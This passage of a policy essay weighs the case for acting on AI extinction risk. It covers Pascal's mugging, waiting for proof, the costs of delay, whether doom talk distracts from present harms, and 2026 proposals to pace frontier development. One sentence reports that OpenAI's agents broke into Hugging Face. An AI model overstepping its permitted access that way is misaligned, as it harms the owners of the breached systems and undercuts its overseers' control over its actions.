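Bostrom's case for making the prevention of extinction a global priority uses much larger numbers. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10 quadrillion people could still live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. But this assumes that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will also avoid the rest. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last about five centuries instead of ten million centuries, and preventing extinction today would be worth far less. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who care mostly about the distant future have many other ways to improve it that may be just as valuable.

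The case for public concern doesn't depend on these numbers. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that they all die by 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any improbability, people can justify anything by imagining something bad enough. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You would be almost certain that the stranger was lying, but the stranger can easily name a bigger number, and that number can grow much faster than your doubt.

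Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for it. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

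In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses the argument about future generations. He asks Pascal to buy him a pint, saying the £2 could make the difference in whether a vaccine is made in time to stop a plague. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. By Bostrom's estimate of 10 quadrillion future lives, buying the pint would still save ten lives on average.

One response is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. But EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so the same danger can fall on either side of the cut-off depending on the period used. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) instead adapts an old objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, which is that there are many possible gods and some might reward disbelief.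 Similarly, another mugger might reward you for keeping your wallet.

Whichever reply is right, the objection applies only to tiny probabilities, and the evidence on AI doesn't support a tiny one. If each of the five claims in the case for concern had only a 10 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five are true would be 1 in 100,000. But AI already does much of the work of AI research, and estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. It is hard to justify putting the probability of either of those two claims as low as 10 per cent.

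Extinction depends on further assumptions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, find little agreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some theorists consider extinction the default outcome, while others doubt that the risk is large enough to take seriously. That disagreement is a reason to be very uncertain about the risk, which is very different from being almost sure that a mugger is lying.

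Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are sceptical of probability estimates. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but they searched for papers in September 2024, before companies had published most of their data on automated research. A government that declines to estimate the probability also still has to decide whether to act, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were small.

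Even when the risk of catastrophe is substantial, one person's chance of preventing it can be tiny. If there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a letter to a legislator would have a one in a billion chance of preventing it, the letter has a 1 in 20 billion chance of making the difference. A government that can change how every company in its country develops AI has a much better chance. The mugging objection is therefore weaker against public policy than against asking individuals to make large sacrifices.

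### Whether to wait for proof

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the danger arrives slowly, but Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Because some safeguards take years to establish, they argue, governments have to prepare before knowing whether those safeguards will be necessary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

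Reassurance about AI can quickly go out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. Little more than a year later, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. Brookings' priorities might still be right, but one of its main reasons for not hurrying no longer held.

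How harmful it is to wait depends on how well late preparation works. Suppose the danger in the first example has a 5 per cent chance of being real. Preparing now costs 1 whether or not the danger is real. Someone who waits for proof has to prepare only if it is real, but may then avoid less of the loss.

| Strategy | Share of the loss avoided | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10% | 4.00 |
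| Wait, and late preparation works almost as well | 9% | 4.45 |
| Wait, and late preparation works less than half as well | 4% | 1.95 |
| Wait, and proof comes too late | none | 0 |
| Pay a fifth of the cost now and the rest after proof | 9.5% | 4.51 |

Waiting is better than preparing now only if late preparation still avoids more than about 8 per cent of the loss. The last row assumes that people can build the tools cheaply in advance and use them only if the evidence gets stronger, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues recommend.

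Proof of the danger may also be unusually hard to get. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A very convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe, and anyone who knew a workable route to extinction would be wise not to publish it. These problems help explain the lack of proof, but they would exist even if the danger did not, so they aren't evidence of danger. They also don't prevent companies from measuring whether AI research is accelerating.

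### False alarms and lost benefits

If people prepare for every danger with a 1 per cent chance of happening, about 99 out of 100 of their alarms will be false. That may be acceptable if each alarm takes little effort to act on, but people also stop listening after repeated false alarms. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. AI companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. This makes the next warning easier to dismiss, although it doesn't show that the first was wrong about the longer term.

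Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually let doctors prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.075 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300, to prevent as many deaths as it caused. It could easily do so if it gave researchers time to solve a serious safety problem, but not if it merely let a less careful rival take the lead.

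The economic cost of delay also lasts. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year, delaying it by a year would leave the economy about 3 per cent smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. In return for some of that loss, displaced workers would have more time to find new jobs.

The power to slow AI can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The government and that company could then gain the kind of unchecked power that makes an intelligence explosion dangerous.

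### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis and colleagues describe other critics who say that speculation about runaway AI takes attention and money from problems such as the policing of vulnerable groups and society's dependence on a few large companies. Price replies that people can care about both present and future risks, and that sensible regulation has to deal with both.

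Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

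Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points in the same experiments, although the second increase could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allow for the number of tests they ran. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

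The only real sign of distraction came in the second experiment. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint, which is about politicians' time and research budgets. A parliament that spends a month on one AI bill has one month less for other bills, whatever voters think. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read the headlines, so they can't show what years of coverage would do.

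Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results are useful to campaigners, but a message's persuasiveness doesn't show how serious the danger is.

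### Attention, preparation and restriction

Giving attention to a danger costs much less than restricting a technology, so it takes much less evidence to justify. The table uses invented costs and a loss of 1,000.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss avoided | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: collect data and study the danger | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Preparation: build safeguards in advance | 1 | 10% | 1% |
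| Restriction: slow or block development | 100 | 30% | 33% |

If the loss were 100 times larger, each threshold would be 100 times lower, but restriction would still require far stronger evidence than attention would. People who disagree about the size of the danger can therefore still agree to start with attention.

Reporting is the least burdensome of the current proposals. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to tell officials and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what incidents their internal systems cause. Companies would also have to report the spending figures needed to estimate returns to research. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what to measure. Reporting takes staff time and could expose trade secrets, but sceptics have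 reason to support it too, because the data might show that the acceleration is fading.

The case for preparing to support displaced workers depends on the chance of large job losses from any cause, which is higher than the chance of an intelligence explosion. A government could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits and funds more training places whenever job losses exceed a set level. If losses never reached that level, the programme would cost very little.

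The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 are also asking for preparation. They want tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August, 1,324 people had signed the statement, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Willison (2026).

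Tools for checking that rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down matter because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, even if every company would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reliable tools would make a joint slowdown more realistic. They would also make an unnecessary slowdown easier to impose, so using them should require much stronger evidence than building them.

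Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a wait would slow development most when progress was fastest. Waiting 90 days between generations would lengthen a one-year development cycle by a quarter, but would make a one-month cycle four times as long. A fixed delay would also rule out a finite-time singularity in the mathematical models, though companies might avoid the delay by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model. By the earlier calculation, if a 90-day wait delayed medical progress by 90 days, it would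 have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost through the delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour, Axios reported in December 2026. The charge is plausible because the cost of meeting safety rules can be similar for large and small companies. If outside testing cost $20 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily absorb the cost, but a start-up with $50 million might have to give up. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest reporting and auditing rules only to companies whose AI is at the frontier or above some threshold of research ability. Limiting Amodei's rules in the same way would spare most start-ups, though not one about to catch up with the leaders.

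Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture without rejecting Amodei's plan. They could use a levy on the largest companies to pay for testing smaller companies' models, and let independent evaluators decide which models are strong enough to trigger a wait.
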